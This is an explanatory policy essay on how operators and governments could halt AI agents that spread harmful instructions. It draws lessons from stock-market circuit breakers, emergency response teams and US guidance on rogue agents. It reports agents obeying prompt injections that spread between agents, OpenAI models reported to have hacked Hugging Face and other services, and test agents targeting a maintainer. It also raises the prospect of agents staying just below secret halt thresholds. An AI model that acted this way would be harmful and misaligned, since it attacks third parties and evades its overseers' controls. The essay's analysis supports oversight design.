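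Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI could therefore meet both targets and still take about an hour to stop a job. If each infected agent passed a harmful instruction to two new agents every ten minutes, the number infected would triple each time, growing from one to 729 within that hour.

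OpenAI owns its infrastructure and knows which jobs are running on it, so it can monitor them and stop them without anyone's permission. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI can decide by itself to pay that.

None of this applies to the freight company's attack. Reid and colleagues find that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to build a joint mechanism. They also find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a wide halt that interrupted other people's business.

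A marketplace's terms can give it the power to pause trading. But it has no such agreement with companies outside the marketplace, and breaking into their systems to stop an infected agent could be a crime. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies defend their own systems, but it didn't protect measures that seriously harmed someone else's.

With a court's authorisation, a state can act across many private systems at once. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete attackers' software from hundreds of computers in the United States that ran Microsoft's email server program, without first asking their owners. But the operation came more than a month after Microsoft had disclosed the attacks.

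### What stock exchanges can teach

American stock exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops on every exchange for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges adopted these rules, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approved them. The halts are automatic, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop trading.

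Very short pauses can help too. Reid and colleagues mention the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 because trading algorithms contributed to it. During the crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. This rare example of rollback across several operators depended on exact records, common rules and a shared regulator.

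Agents on the open web have none of these. They also have no equivalent of the S&P 500, a single number whose sharp fall everyone accepts as a sign of trouble. A sudden rise in messages between agents could mean an attack or a popular sale. Stock traders are also used to interruptions because the market closes every night, while a hospital supplier may need its agents at any hour.

A badly designed halt can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, once after less than half an hour, and the regulator then suspended it.

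Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers for a halt secret, since agents might otherwise keep their activity just below the thresholds. Secrecy could also reduce the rush to act before a halt. But a secret trigger is easier to abuse, because the companies it affects can't tell whether the operator followed the rules. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what kinds of events can cause a halt and how long it can last, and to let an independent auditor see the thresholds.

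### What emergency response teams can teach

In November 1988, a program called the Morris worm copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Many administrators disconnected their networks to protect them, so they could not receive the emails explaining the fix. The US Defense Department's research agency then funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments, universities and companies now run hundreds of these teams.

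These teams normally act on a report rather than an automatic trigger. Staff check the report, warn those at risk and help coordinate a repair, often keeping the details confidential until the repair is ready. Such a team could have connected the three anomalies in the freight company's case if the companies had reported them. It could also give rivals a contact who doesn't sell a competing agent.

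Most teams can advise private companies but can't give them orders. Some public agencies have more power over government systems. In December 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect certain SolarWinds network management software after attackers hid malicious code in its updates. The order didn't bind private companies that used the same software.

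The analogy also weakens because agents are less predictable than ordinary software. Engineers can usually reproduce a flaw in a program and give every user the same fix. An agent may follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next ten times, and agents built on different models may need different fixes. Staff who review reports by hand are also too slow for an instruction that can reach hundreds of companies within hours.

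A response team and an automatic pause would therefore work better together than alone. Whoever controls an interaction point could pause it for a few minutes while the team compared reports from several companies and told each one what to remove. Someone would still have to fund a team with experts on agents and persuade companies to trust it. The Future Society (2026), in a report on a policy roundtable in Athens, found that incidents come to light too late and that the capacity to respond to them "exists on paper only".

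### American guidance on rogue agents

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the AI systems involved. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

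Under the guidance, these organisations should give agents only the access they need and limit communication between agents to intended channels. They should build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. They should also hold drills, monitor for unexpected activity, preserve evidence and check that containment works before they restart. After an incident, they should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

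The guidance's clearest practical help for those harmed is its recommendation that organisations set up channels through which affected outsiders can report incidents and provide information. Such a channel could have helped the software maintainer whom AISI's test agents targeted in July. But the practices are voluntary, so victims gain no right to an answer, to the agent's logs or to compensation. In an opinion piece from 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

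That criticism seems fair for anyone protected only by the guidance, although they may still be able to sue under existing law. Victims also have to know whom to contact. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face also hacked four other services, which were still unnamed in August.

The guidance also doesn't fit the freight company's case well. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as following instructions, so the guidance doesn't treat the injection as the main cause of a control incident. This makes sense for studying why agents go wrong, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance covers attacks. But the retailer with one strange connection in its log can't yet know whether an attacker or the agent was responsible, so its reporting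 channel should accept reports of both.

CISA has since addressed attacks by people using agents. In early December, it issued defensive guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure operators, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

### The dangers of a shutdown power

A short pause can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Suppose pausing a marketplace for ten minutes costs its users $50,000, and ten more minutes of a real attack would cost them $1 million. The pause breaks even if the alarm has a 5% chance of being real (0.05 × $1 million = $50,000), so 19 out of 20 pauses could be mistakes. This doesn't justify keeping the marketplace closed all day. Investigators learn more during the pause, and if the chance of a real attack falls below 5%, the marketplace should reopen.

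The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. A hospital that runs out of supplies during a halt gains little if the halt protects a retailer's messages. Tomašev and colleagues would limit the widest pause to non-essential activity, so someone has to decide beforehand what is essential. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends that companies work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking their services, and what they would lose by doing nothing. A hospital supplier might, for example, keep a way for staff to take orders by phone.

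Halts are likely to be too broad when operators don't know how far a problem has spread. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". Better monitoring would allow narrower halts, but it would also give someone a detailed record of who deals with whom. A record that helps trace a malicious instruction could reveal that a hospital is short of a drug, or that two companies are discussing a merger.

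Microsoft notes that privacy-by-design defaults leave investigators with fewer records. Companies could reduce this conflict between privacy and investigation by keeping their own logs and searching them for a particular malicious text when the response team asks, instead of sending everything to one database. This would be slower, and a company might search carelessly or hide what it found.

People could also abuse the switch. A marketplace could pause a rival's agents on the busiest shopping day and claim it was a precaution, and a government could stop agents that help people organise a protest. An attacker could fake the warning signs to cause a shutdown. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that whoever takes control of the central infrastructure could disable its safeguards or use them to cause harm.

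A time limit would reduce the damage from most of these abuses. An operator might be allowed to pause suspicious agents for up to an hour, but need an independent body's approval to extend the pause. The operator could have legal protection for honest mistakes and pay for losses when it acted in bad faith. An hour is long enough to ruin a competitor's sale, so the independent body would need the power to end a pause early and to order compensation.
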